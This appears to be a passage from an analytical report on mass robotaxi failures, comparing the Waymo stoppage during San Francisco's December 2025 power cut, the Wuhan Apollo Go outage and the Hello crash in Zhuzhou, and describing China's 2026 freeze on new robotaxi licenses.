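On-board fallback means the car can finish its minimal risk maneuver in a sensible place without outside help. It is the most useful of these remedies because it works for several triggers, including ones nobody has thought of yet. According to Wang Tiemei's *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (2026), the final draft of China's mandatory safety standard, completed in June 2026, moves in this direction by barring automated cars from relying on remote help.

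Fallback also has limits, because a hundred cars that leave the ring roads together need a hundred places to stop, and many may head for the same exits. An operator could prepare by storing a list of suitable places in each car and assigning neighboring cars to different ones while they still have a connection. It could test this by deliberately cutting the connection, first for one car on a closed track and later for a larger group on quiet roads at night.

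An operator can stage commands and updates by sending them to a few cars first. In a fleet of 1,000, it might send an update to five cars, wait ten minutes, send it to 50 more, and continue to the rest only if all of those are still driving normally. An error that appeared within the ten minutes would then stop five cars instead of hundreds. The operator can also delay an update until a car is parked.

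Stop commands are harder to send out in stages, because an operator that discovers a dangerous defect needs to reach every car immediately. The operator therefore needs a way to bypass the stages, and an engineer in a hurry could use it for the wrong purpose. To reduce this risk, the operator could require a second employee to approve any command to more than a handful of cars. It could also program the cars to respond to a stop command by stopping at the next safe place, unless the command specifies an immediate halt. If the Carscoops story is true, either safeguard might have prevented most of the outage.

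Separate regional servers divide the fleet into groups that don't depend on each other. If 1,000 cars are split evenly among ten server groups, the failure of one group stops at most 100 cars. That is close to the number that stopped in Wuhan, so Baidu may already have divided its fleet this way, though this is only a guess. Smaller groups would reduce the damage further. Mixing the groups geographically would also help, because the cars on any one bridge would then depend on different servers. But the division doesn't help if a bug in software that all the servers run makes them all fail.

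Backup links connect each car through a second mobile carrier or a satellite. If each of two links is down for one hour in every thousand and their failures are independent, both are down at once for one hour in a million. But a second link does not help if both lead to the same Baidu server and that server fails. Since the passengers' phones worked, backup links probably would not have prevented the Wuhan outage.

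Spare rescue crews would have got the passengers out sooner, though they would not have kept any car moving. The operator in the invented example would need 50 crews to clear 100 cars in an hour, but on a normal day, with one stopped car, it would need only one crew for half an hour. A company is unlikely to pay the other 49 to wait for an outage. It could instead agree in advance with towing companies and the police on who goes where, and give its remote staff a way to release many cars at once after a check.

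Rescuing passengers on expressways first reduces the danger with almost no downside. Suppose 20 of the 100 stopped cars in the example are on expressways. If the ten crews work in random order, some of those 20 passengers will probably wait more than four hours among fast traffic. If the crews start with the expressways, they get all 20 out within an hour, and the longest wait on ordinary streets is still five hours.

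## San Francisco, December 2025: the Waymo stoppage compared with Wuhan

Robotaxis stalled in large numbers in San Francisco about three months before the Wuhan outage. On December 20, 2025, a power cut knocked out many of the city's traffic lights, and cars run by Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped at intersections and sometimes inside them. Nobody disputes that the power cut triggered the stoppage. Waymo and the city both gave state regulators detailed accounts, so the effect of stalled robotaxis on emergency services is better documented in San Francisco than in Wuhan.

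### The evening of the power cut

A fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025). Some traffic lights had failed as early as noon. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger services, that its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic lights for the first few hours. Waymo began calling some cars back at about 3 p.m., but only because its own facilities had lost power.

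At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for remote assistance rose far above the usual level. Staff took longer to answer, and some cars waited in place. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and instructed its cars to park or return to their depots. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

Videos showed cars stopping abruptly with their hazard lights flashing. Some stopped in the middle of an intersection, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Tyler Cervini, a Mission District resident, told Fortune that five Waymo cars were crowding the intersection outside his apartment when his Uber arrived.

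Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they had 1,593 stoppages. The CPUC counts a stoppage when a car stands for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both misreport the stoppages as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Only 829 cars were in the area, so some must have stopped more than once.

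More than 96% of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that roadside crews and tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times. Waymo also points out that some stoppages were unrelated to dark signals, such as when a car was stuck behind another stationary vehicle.

### How a precaution became a backlog

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then cross in order of arrival. But the software sometimes sends a request to a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post from three days after the power cut, that it had introduced these checks early on "out of an abundance of caution". They had worked in smaller outages.

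A modest rise in requests can produce long waits. Suppose 20 employees each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At 50 a minute, the backlog grows by ten every minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach the front. Waiting cars also block the cars behind them, some of which then send requests too.

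Waymo told city supervisors in March 2026 that it had about 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43. The Chinese city of Jiangmen requires one for every three cars, although its remote safety officers must also watch the cars continuously.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if every stoppage happened at a dark signal, fewer than one crossing in four involved a wait of two minutes or more. That rate is decent for a single car, but across the fleet it was enough to block many intersections.

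Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor handling of the queue may have made the delays worse. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. In such a jam, staff need to free the car at the front first, which is hard if their system treats every car separately.

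Waymo told the supervisors it hadn't paused sooner because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because PG&E's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The first reason isn't convincing, because a company can refuse new bookings while it finishes the trips in progress. The pause may not have been Waymo's own idea. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called a Waymo chief executive that day and asked for the cars to be removed immediately, according to an article on Lightsource.

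### What Waymo changed

By the end of January, Waymo had set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, and cars there then ask for confirmation less often. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, made a stronger claim at the March hearing, saying that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Frances Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

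This should prevent most of the backlog in a similar power cut. But the cars need a network to receive information about the blackout, and an earthquake could take out both the power and the mobile network. Smith raised the same problem about remote assistance, which cars cannot receive when all wireless communication is down. A car could partly solve the problem without a connection if its software treated several dark signals in a row as a sign that the whole district had lost power.

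Waymo also promised better emergency procedures and more training for first responders. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response program, took "full responsibility" for the communication gaps but could not tell the supervisors how many extra people the company had hired for surges. The city's emergency and fire departments wanted their "avoid the area" messages to feed directly into Waymo's software, but Cooper would not commit to that at the hearing.

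### Ambulances, fire engines and buses

The city identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, according to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, so the suspension evidently did not clear the streets quickly.

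Three of the incidents affected the fire department:

- At about 2:20 p.m., the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters had to move it to let other units in.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car on the way. Staff called the company at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- A fire unit on its way to a fire near Grant Avenue found a Waymo car blocking the whole street. The first unit had reached the fire within four minutes, but a dispatcher trying to get the car removed was still on hold 21 minutes after the city first told driverless car companies to avoid the area.

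Stalled Waymo cars also blocked public transit vehicles in seven incidents, one of them for 41 minutes.

City dispatchers called Waymo's telephone hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were busy because 911 calls were about 40% above average that day.

The SFMTA warns that its records probably miss many incidents because staff were busy with the emergency, and that the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the power outage. The city also wants more say over robotaxis, which gives it a reason to stress the damage. But its account of the three fire department incidents is quite credible because it comes from dispatch records with times to the minute. The city says first responders moved cars in at least four incidents, while Waymo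 says it knows of two.

### What California did in 2026

San Francisco could do little by itself because the state regulates driverless cars. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use public roads, and the CPUC decides whether they may carry passengers.

The CPUC said within days that it was looking into the stoppages. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a conference on January 9, Waymo's representative refused to tell the commission how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later the company voluntarily released the number, 1,593, without giving up its claim to keep such data confidential. San Francisco still did not have the times and places of the stops, which it would need to plan for the next emergency.

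The city asked the regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and joint exercises to test them. The CPUC has been slow to act on the request. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a commissioner's proposal from September, covers exemptions, permit reinstatement, airports and other administrative matters, but has no section on stoppages or emergency plans. In August, the commission had approved Waymo's expansion to the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and much of Southern California, according to *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026).

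A 2024 state law, AB 1777, has done more. Since July 1, 2026, it has required companies to run an emergency line on which first responders can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. Each driverless car must also have a device that lets responders beside it talk to remote staff. The 30-second requirement directly addresses the 53-minute call, although reaching an operator does not by itself get a stopped car moved.

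A second bill, SB 1246, would set standards for remote staff and for the technicians who attend stalled cars. *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026), an article by a lobbyist for California's cities, says existing law does not require companies to send anyone to the scene. The bill would also require remote drivers to be based in the United States, a response to Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines. The legislature passed it and sent it to the governor. Waymo says the location of its staff made no difference in December. That seems right, since the problem was that staff gave too few answers per minute.

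California's strictest measure against Waymo in 2026 addressed a different danger. On November 11, the DMV banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and one had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic.

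### Later stoppages in San Francisco

Groups of Waymo cars blocked San Francisco's streets at least twice more in 2026, for other reasons. After the July 4 fireworks, dozens got stuck in heavy traffic in the Presidio, a large park, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Mayor Lurie then wrote to California's transportation secretary, asking for statewide standards for major events and emergencies. He also cited reports that the manual override for first responders had not worked as designed.

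On November 18, several cars caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets, and Waymo suspended service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, it paused service again before more storms arrived. The second pause began at 4 a.m. and was indefinite, according to Barmann (2026) in *Monday Morning Headlines*.

The update for dark signals could not have prevented either stoppage. A company can't write a rule for every event that affects a whole district, so an early pause is a sensible general precaution. In December 2025, Waymo did not pause until almost six hours after the first signals failed. But in *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026), Smith said that pausing can't be a permanent answer, because people such as hospital technicians still have to get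 to work. Pauses will disrupt more people as more depend on robotaxis.

### San Francisco and Wuhan side by side

Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) calls the San Francisco stoppage similar to Wuhan's but "less dramatic". It was less dramatic for passengers, but the documented harm to emergency services was worse in San Francisco. This may only be because San Francisco officials published their records and Wuhan officials did not.

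| | San Francisco | Wuhan |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | External: a power cut that darkened traffic lights | Probably internal, but nobody has published a finding |
| Shared dependency | Remote staff who confirmed crossings | Probably Baidu's cloud platform |
| Scale | 1,593 stoppages among 829 cars | At least 100 cars |
| Roads | City streets, especially intersections | Elevated ring roads and other main roads, some with fast traffic |
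| Reported harm | Delays to an ambulance, fire crews and buses | Stranded passengers and rear-end collisions, no injuries |
| Time to clear | Most cars drove on by themselves; some blocked the way for about 40 minutes | Up to two hours for some passengers, several hours for the roads |
| Company disclosure | Explanation after three days, figures after six weeks | No public explanation in eight months |
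| Official response | Hearings and new duties for operators, while expansion went on | A nationwide freeze on new licenses |

Because the trigger was external, Waymo had a warning that Baidu probably never had. Five hours passed between the first dark signals and the surge in requests, and a pause at 3 p.m. would have prevented most of the trouble. The Wuhan cars seem to have stopped within a fairly short time of each other, so an operator could have done little but clear up afterwards.

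Waymo's shared resource, its remote staff, also failed less severely. They responded slowly but kept responding, and the company could still order its fleet to pull over and park. If the Wuhan cars really lost their connection to the platform, Baidu could not send them that order. In that case, more remote staff would have hardly helped until someone restored the connection, though they would have helped a great deal in San Francisco.

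The Wuhan stops were more dangerous for the people in the cars because the traffic around them was faster. In San Francisco, drivers approaching a dark intersection were supposed to stop, and those in a jam were already moving slowly. A truck travelling at 80 km/h on a ring road has four times the kinetic energy it would have at 40 km/h.

Waymo was much more open than Baidu, though partly under pressure, and it declined to tell the supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. Still, outsiders can check its explanation against the city's records and argue about the remedy, as Koopman and Smith have done. Nobody outside Baidu and the Chinese authorities can do either for Wuhan.

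China stopped operators from adding cars nationwide, including companies whose cars had not failed, while California let Waymo expand as the state worked on new rules. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) noted in May that the United States had no federal law on the safety of automated vehicles. The Chinese approach limits how large the next failure can be. California's produced more public information, but the CPUC approved a much larger service area before requiring the emergency plans that San Francisco had asked for. Regulators would do better to publish the facts and allow each expansion only after a successful emergency exercise.

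### Whether stopping was the safe choice

Defenders of both companies can argue that stopping was the safe thing for the cars to do. A Waymo customer named Riva said in Fortune (2025) that "it's better safe than sorry". In Wuhan, anonymous industry insiders described the stop as a strategy to ensure safety.

The argument has some merit in San Francisco. A car that misjudges a dark intersection can hit a pedestrian or the side of another car, and neither Waymo nor the city reported that a stalled car had injured anyone. The safety benefit of waiting depends on how often the cars would have been wrong without help. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 10,000 dark crossings and remote staff catch all of them. The checks would then have prevented, on average, less than one dangerous crossing that day, while causing up to 1,593 long stops. If the software makes such a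 mistake in one of every 100 crossings, the checks would have prevented about 70.

Waymo does not seem to have published this error rate. But it now lets its cars cross without requesting confirmation during a regional outage, so it presumably believes the rate is low. If it is, most of the waiting in December did little to improve safety.

Where a car stops also matters, because a car in the middle of an intersection is a hazard, while one just before the stop line is mainly an obstacle. Smith has argued for years that the definition of a minimal risk condition should set a minimum standard, so that not every stop qualifies. On this view, a system that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, is arguably Level 3, because it still needs a person to resolve the problem. If regulators adopted this reading, some of the stops in both cities would count as failures of the automation,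 even though the software worked as designed.

The defense is weakest as applied to people outside the cars, such as the patient waiting for the delayed ambulance, who did not benefit from the car's caution.

Waymo's cars could probably have pulled over and parked on their own after, say, three minutes without an answer, rather than waiting in the intersection or driving on blindly, since they could already do so when the company told them to. Gridlock would still have trapped some of them, but the others would have cleared the intersection, and their passengers would have lost only a little more time.

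## Zhuzhou, December 2025: the Hello accident and earlier robotaxi accidents in China

Two weeks before the San Francisco power cut, a robotaxi operated by Hello, a Shanghai company best known for shared bicycles, hit two people in Zhuzhou, in the central Chinese province of Hunan. The crash may have been the first known robotaxi accident in China to cause serious injury, according to an industry insider in Caixin's *Robotaxi Crash in Hunan Stokes Fears of Regulatory Backlash* (2025). The authorities responded mainly in Zhuzhou, whereas the Wuhan outage, in which police reported no injuries, led to a nationwide freeze on new licenses.

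### The accident on December 6

Zhuzhou's traffic police received an emergency call at around 10 a.m. on December 6, 2025, according to Zhang's *Robotaxi of Ant-Backed Hellobike Hits Two Pedestrians in China's Zhuzhou*. The robotaxi was heading south and had just passed a pedestrian crossing, according to local authorities cited in Ngo's (2025) *China's first major robotaxi crash leaves two pedestrians in intensive care*. Videos show police officers and passersby lifting the car off a trapped person who was wearing a helmet and bleeding from the face. The helmet suggests that this person was riding or pushing an electric bike, but the reports call both victims pedestrians.

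Staff at a Zhuzhou hospital told reporters that it had treated both people but, according to Zhang, gave no details of their condition. The Wire China's *A Slow but Steady Acceleration*, an article from early 2026, reports that a hospital confirmed both were in intensive care. Nobody seems to have reported how well they recovered.

It is unclear whether a safety driver was in the car. The driver's seat was probably empty, since none of the accounts mentions a safety driver and the head of Hello's local operation had said that drivers in a remote center could take over at any time. But cities such as Wuxi let a company remove the safety driver only after a stage with one on board, and Hello had been running trials in Zhuzhou for just four months. A remote driver could hardly have prevented the collision, because they would first have had to notice the danger on a delayed video feed.

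The best available explanation is a slippery road. A person familiar with the matter told The Wire China that street cleaning had left the road slick and the car couldn't stop in time. Zhou and Lin report in *Hello robotaxi crash tests China's autonomous-driving rollout as liability questions linger* that residents also described days of heavy street sprinkling to the news outlet Jiemian.

This is physically plausible. With typical friction values (0.7 on dry asphalt, 0.4 on a slippery wet surface), a car braking from 50 km/h needs about 14 meters to stop on a dry road and 25 on a wet one. If it had slowed to 38 km/h beforehand, it could have stopped within about 14 meters even on the wet road. Road surface is also one of the operating limits in the Xiamen draft rules. If the car really was too fast for the conditions, the wet road explains the accident, but the software should still have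 slowed the car down.

The police had not assigned fault when the first reports appeared. They later collected evidence from Hello and commissioned technical tests of the car, according to *Incident 1538* (2026) in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harm involving AI. The test results do not seem to be public. Hello issued no statement in the first days, and The Wire China found that the company still had not addressed the accident publicly.

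The missing finding matters for the victims' claims. You Yunting, a lawyer quoted by Zhou and Lin, said the platform operator would be liable if the police blamed the car. He Huan, a lawyer quoted by Zhang, said Hello must bear civil liability first, whatever the technical cause. Zhang adds that operators in robotaxi pilots need at least 5 million yuan (about $700,000) of accident liability insurance per vehicle. A claim against a technology supplier would be harder, because the victims might have to prove that it knowingly supplied a defective system, and outsiders rarely get the necessary data.

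### The collision eight days earlier

A passenger in Zhuzhou said that her Hello robotaxi had hit another vehicle on November 28, before the December accident, and then driven on for about 200 meters to her destination. Chinese traffic rules require drivers to stop immediately after a collision and preserve the scene. The passenger noticed no sign of a remote takeover, but customer service later told her that a safety operator had intervened.

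If customer service was right, an employee either drove the car away from a collision or let it keep driving. Otherwise, the software drove it away without human input, perhaps because it didn't detect the impact. Either would have been a good reason to take the cars off the road until somebody understood what had happened, but Hello was still running them on December 6.

In Wuhan, cars stopped when they should have driven a little farther, but after a collision, stopping on the spot is usually right. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked, ran over her, and then dragged her more than six meters while pulling over. A rule that always sends a car to the roadside would therefore also be dangerous, so the software has to take into account why the car is stopping.

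### How new Hello's service was

Hello entered the business in June 2025, when it founded Shanghai Zaofu Intelligent Technology with the payments group Ant and the battery maker CATL. The partners committed more than 3 billion yuan (about $425 million). In August, Hello received a license for test drives on certain roads in Hunan, according to All About Industries' *Robotaxi accident at the worst possible moment*. It began trials in Zhuzhou the same month, with 20 to 30 cars in daily use. In September it announced plans for more than 50,000 robotaxis by 2027.

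Hello had bought vehicles from Baidu's Apollo Go, according to The Wire China's source, and the AI Incident Database lists Baidu's Apollo RT6 as allegedly involved in the accident. The car was not the HR1, the model Hello had unveiled in September. Whose software was driving is less clear. A former employee told Jiemian that Hello's team relied heavily on off-the-shelf technology and developed few algorithms of its own, which suggests the software was Baidu's. But Hello had considered buying Baidu's high-precision maps and did not buy them, so its cars may have run a different setup from Apollo Go's.

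Hello's cars had driven just over 70,000 kilometers by August, without an accident. Baidu's had driven 240 million by November, according to its chief executive. In 网易's *对话哈啰Robotaxi CTO于乾坤* (2026), an interview on the Chinese portal NetEase, Yu Qiankun, the technology chief of Hello's robotaxi business, later said that a leading operator's staff should need to step in to prevent a collision only about once in 100,000 kilometers. Hello's cars had driven less than that in total when the company started in Zhuzhou, so their record could not have shown that they were anywhere near this level.

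The Wire China's source also partly blamed the hasty rollout, saying that Hello lacked the data, operating experience and infrastructure to run the cars safely. That seems a fair criticism even if the wet road was the immediate cause, because an experienced operator would have encountered many wet roads before.

### The suspension and Hello's return elsewhere

Hello's customer service said the company had suspended its driverless service in Zhuzhou. The Wire China and the AI Incident Database attribute the suspension to the authorities. Both accounts may be right if Hello stopped first and an official order followed. 赵 (2026), in *哈啰Robotaxi再获1亿美元融资，投后估值近30亿美元*, reports more broadly that Zhuzhou suspended all driverless vehicle operations. If that included other companies' vehicles, the suspension was a smaller version of the national authorities' action in April 2026.

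The Zhuzhou service does not appear to have resumed. An AI Incident Database entry created on June 18, 2026, describes it as still suspended. In late July, 网易's *对话｜哈啰Robotaxi联创&CTO于乾坤* (2026), another interview with Yu Qiankun, listed the cities where Hello was operating, testing or about to start, and Zhuzhou was not among them.

After the accident, Hello's app had also refused bookings in Liyang, in the eastern province of Jiangsu, but by July 2026 the company was running a regular commercial service there. It was also testing in Guangzhou, Changzhou and Shanghai, and preparing to start in several more cities, including Changsha, the capital of Hunan. By September it had built more than 100 HR1 cars and raised about $100 million at a valuation of nearly $3 billion. A Shanghai state fund led the investment.

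Chen Liteng, an analyst quoted by Zhao, thinks the accident damaged regulators' trust in Hello and will make cities more careful about approving its pilots. The money from Shanghai suggests that the damage was limited. Asked about safety, Li Zhichao, the robotaxi unit's finance chief, described six layers of redundancy but did not mention what went wrong in Zhuzhou in the quoted answer. Hello's target for 2027 is now reported as 10,000 cars, a fifth of the number reported in 2025 but still about a hundred times as many as it had built by September.

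### Earlier Apollo Go accidents

An Apollo Go car hit a pedestrian in Wuhan on July 7, 2024, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page for Baidu. Baidu said the car started moving when its light turned green and made minor contact with the person, who was reportedly crossing against the light. A hospital examination found no obvious external injuries, according to the company's statement in ABC News' *A driverless car hits a person crossing against the light in China*. Many people on Chinese social media sided with Baidu.

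The pedestrian may well have broken the rules, but the car could still have driven badly. A careful human driver checks that the crossing is empty before moving off on green, and sensors on every side should make this easier for a robotaxi than for a person. In its account, Baidu does not explain why the car moved while somebody was in front of it.

In August 2025, an Apollo Go car carrying a passenger drove into a construction pit in Chongqing, a large city in southwestern China. The passenger was unharmed. Roadworks are difficult for robotaxis because the stored map may still show an intact road, so the car has to recognize from its sensors that the surface is missing. A pit is harder to detect than a row of cones because a sensor designed to detect objects standing on the road may miss it. Waymo's cars later had similar trouble with roadworks in California.

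Each accident involved one car and caused little or no physical harm. Neither seems to have led to a national halt by itself, although the Wuhan collision happened in the same summer as a dispute that did.

### The permit pause of 2024 and 2025

Bloomberg wrote in April 2026 that the new freeze was at least the second time regulators had paused permits because of a "Baidu-related incident". According to the article, which The Star published as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, the earlier incident was a protest by Wuhan residents who feared that Apollo Go would put taxi drivers out of work. Regulators froze approvals in late 2024 to calm the public and resumed them in early 2025.

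The anger had an economic basis. Baidu had charged less than human drivers, and one Wuhan taxi company complained in a public letter that technology was causing people at the bottom of society to starve. According to The Wire China, the city government then scaled back its support, which slowed Apollo Go's expansion.

Caixin's digest dates the start of the pause, which it calls a "policy cooling-off period", to mid-2024, a few months before Bloomberg's date. Officials may have slowed approvals informally that summer and stopped them later. CarExpert's *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage* attributes the earlier suspension to "a similar stoppage in late 2024". This is probably a misreading of Bloomberg, which does not connect Apollo Go's map fault of August 2024 with the permits.

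The earlier pause shows that Chinese regulators were willing to stop new permits nationwide in response to public anger in one large city, even without a serious accident.

### Why the response to Zhuzhou stayed mostly local

The simplest reason is that the city could handle the problem itself. Hello had at most about 30 cars in daily use there, and taking them off the road removed the immediate danger. A collision between a car and two people is also routine for traffic police to investigate, and its cause may be the road or the victims' behavior as much as the software.

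The Wuhan outage differed from these accidents because one cause had probably disabled a hundred or more cars at once, and any operator with a central platform might have the same weakness. Hu describes a single faulty robotaxi as a product problem and a hundred stopped in traffic as closer to an infrastructure problem. Far more people also witnessed the outage, and after the protests of 2024, officials had reason to worry about how the public would react.

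These reasons make the difference understandable, but they don't show that Zhuzhou deserved so little national attention. With about 25 cars over four months, Hello had one serious accident in roughly 100 car-months. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars would have one every three days, and Hello was planning for 50,000 cars. The true rate could easily be much lower, since this estimate rests on a single accident. But even at a fortieth of that rate, near the bottom of the usual 95% confidence interval, the 1,000-car fleet would have a serious accident about every four months.

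Whether a local response was enough also depends on whose software was driving the car. If the cause was Hello's inexperience or its own modifications, suspending Hello was reasonable. If the car ran Baidu's software and that software misjudged the wet road, Apollo Go's much larger fleet could make the same mistake in other cities. The police tests might have shown which of these happened, which is a strong argument for publishing them.

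Authorities also responded beyond the local level, asking all robotaxi operators for reports on how they handle incidents, according to Caixin's digest. The digest is AI-generated and wrongly dates the crash to 2024. It also wrongly reports that the Cruise victim died; Zhang writes that she survived. The request is still plausible, since it would have taken the authorities little effort.

### Whether Zhuzhou influenced the 2026 freeze

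The Zhuzhou accident almost certainly did not trigger the freeze. Nearly four months passed between the accident and the Wuhan outage, apparently without a national halt on permits. Bloomberg's sources said the outage had alarmed the authorities, and the article does not mention Zhuzhou. Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026) also attributes the tightening to the mass outage in March.

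The link between the Zhuzhou accident and the licensing pause comes mainly from commentators. Hu describes the accident as an earlier warning sign and the pause as part of a broader shift toward safety, but cites no official who made the connection.

The Zhuzhou accident quite possibly had a weaker influence. Officials who had dealt with a serious injury in December may have been quicker to act in April. The reports they requested after Zhuzhou concerned emergency procedures, which were also a focus of the self-inspections they ordered after Wuhan. This similarity is weak evidence, though, because any regulator would ask about emergency procedures after a hundred cars had blocked a city's roads.

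The accident had a clearer effect on smaller cities. Before the Wuhan outage, Yang Yongping of the research firm EqualOcean told The Wire China that the Zhuzhou accident had already cooled enthusiasm for robotaxis in those cities. Yang expected local governments to choose their partners more carefully, which would favor operators with long safety records. At the time, those operators would have included Baidu.

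## The freeze on new licenses, April to July 2026

The Chinese government never announced that it had stopped issuing robotaxi permits. On April 14, 2026, two weeks after the Wuhan outage, three ministries announced a safety campaign. Bloomberg reported the freeze two weeks later, citing unnamed sources. The report was very probably right, because an executive of a rival company later discussed the halt without denying it, and Chinese media described its effects.

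### What the ministries announced

Departments of MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of Transport met on April 14. In the English version of their announcement carried by Internet Info Agency (2026), they told local authorities to assess themselves "in light of recent safety incidents", analyze the main problems and correct them. Local authorities also had to refine their policies, supervise road tests from start to finish and get better at handling emergencies. The ministries promised to set up an evaluation system with national, local and company tiers to judge how mature and safe the technology is.

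The announcement does not mention permits. CGTN (2026), the international arm of Chinese state television, described a nationwide "self-inspection and rectification campaign" but did not mention a halt to permits.

Neither English text names Baidu, but *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (Wang and Woo, 2026), a Reuters report published the same day, linked the meeting to the Wuhan outage. The ministries may also have had the Zhuzhou accident in mind. Reuters referred to "a recent incident", while Internet Info Agency referred to several. Both translations may be defensible because Chinese nouns usually have no plural form.

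### What unnamed sources added

Nikkei Asia reported, according to Carscoops, that officials met with eight of China's largest autonomous driving companies and demanded a "comprehensive self-inspection" from them. The officials came from the three ministries and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet and data. This was probably a separate meeting, because the April 14 announcement is addressed to local authorities and Bloomberg's sources describe a meeting with city officials.

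The Cyberspace Administration had reason to attend whatever the cause of the Wuhan outage, because robotaxis constantly film public streets. Its presence therefore does not necessarily mean that officials suspected a network or data problem.

Bloomberg's report of April 29, in The Star, is the main source for what the freeze covered. People familiar with the matter said companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or expand to new cities. The freeze applied only to Level 4 vehicles, and the sources didn't know how long it would last. The Standard reported that Reuters could not immediately verify the report and that the three ministries did not respond to Reuters' questions.

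Services that already had permits kept running, except Apollo Go's in Wuhan, which had been halted separately. Pony.ai and WeRide, Baidu's main Chinese rivals, both said they were operating normally. Pony.ai was carrying passengers in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and said its preparations in Changsha and Hangzhou were "progressing as planned". WeRide said its Chinese services covered more than 1,000 square kilometers.

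More evidence for the freeze came in May. When an analyst asked about reports of a halt on WeRide's May 13 earnings call, founder and chief executive Han Xu called it a "short-term regulatory adjustment rather than structural change", according to Barchart's *WeRide Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*. Han had good reason to deny the reports if they were false, since investors were listening. Later that month, industry sources told Chinese media that many newly added cars could not yet carry passengers, according to EVMagz.

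China Economic Review's *Chinese robotaxi firms expand fleets despite regulatory pause* reports that Pony.ai had more than 1,700 robotaxis by May 24, about 250 more than two months earlier, and that WeRide's Chinese fleet grew by about 200 between late March and the end of April, to roughly 1,000. These increases do not necessarily contradict the freeze, because a company can count a car as part of its fleet before the car has permission to carry anyone. Pony.ai's total also includes cars abroad, and some of WeRide's new cars may have received their permits before the freeze, whose exact starting date is unknown.

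### How a halt can work without a written order

No written order to stop issuing permits seems to have been published. The ministries may have circulated one internally, or officials may have given the instruction at a meeting. *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, Ministry of Public Security* (2026), from the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, lists even the April 14 measures as "under deliberation" rather than as binding rules.

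The ministries didn't need a public order because cities issue the permits, and several city offices have to cooperate on each one. Under Xiamen's draft rules, the industry bureau coordinates the process and checks vehicles against MIIT's product approvals, the transport bureau is responsible for commercial operation, and the traffic police issue temporary plates. These three offices correspond to the three ministries at the April 14 meeting. Under Shenzhen's draft revised rules, the transport, industry and planning authorities form a joint group with the traffic police.

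A company that wants to add 50 cars needs the joint group's approval and then the plates. If the group doesn't schedule the review, or the police don't issue the plates, the cars can't go on the road, even though no official has rejected the application or canceled an existing permit. City bureaus answer to their city governments but also take guidance from the ministry above them, so a verbal request from Beijing could be enough to make them wait.

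This would also explain the scope of the freeze, since adding cars, starting new tests and expanding to new cities all require new approval, while continuing existing services does not.

Under an unwritten halt, a company that gets no answer to its application has no decision to challenge. It also can't look up what the halt covers or what it must do to end it. When permits resumed after three months without published rules for the halt, WeRide said it welcomed a "clear, stable and predictable regulatory environment".

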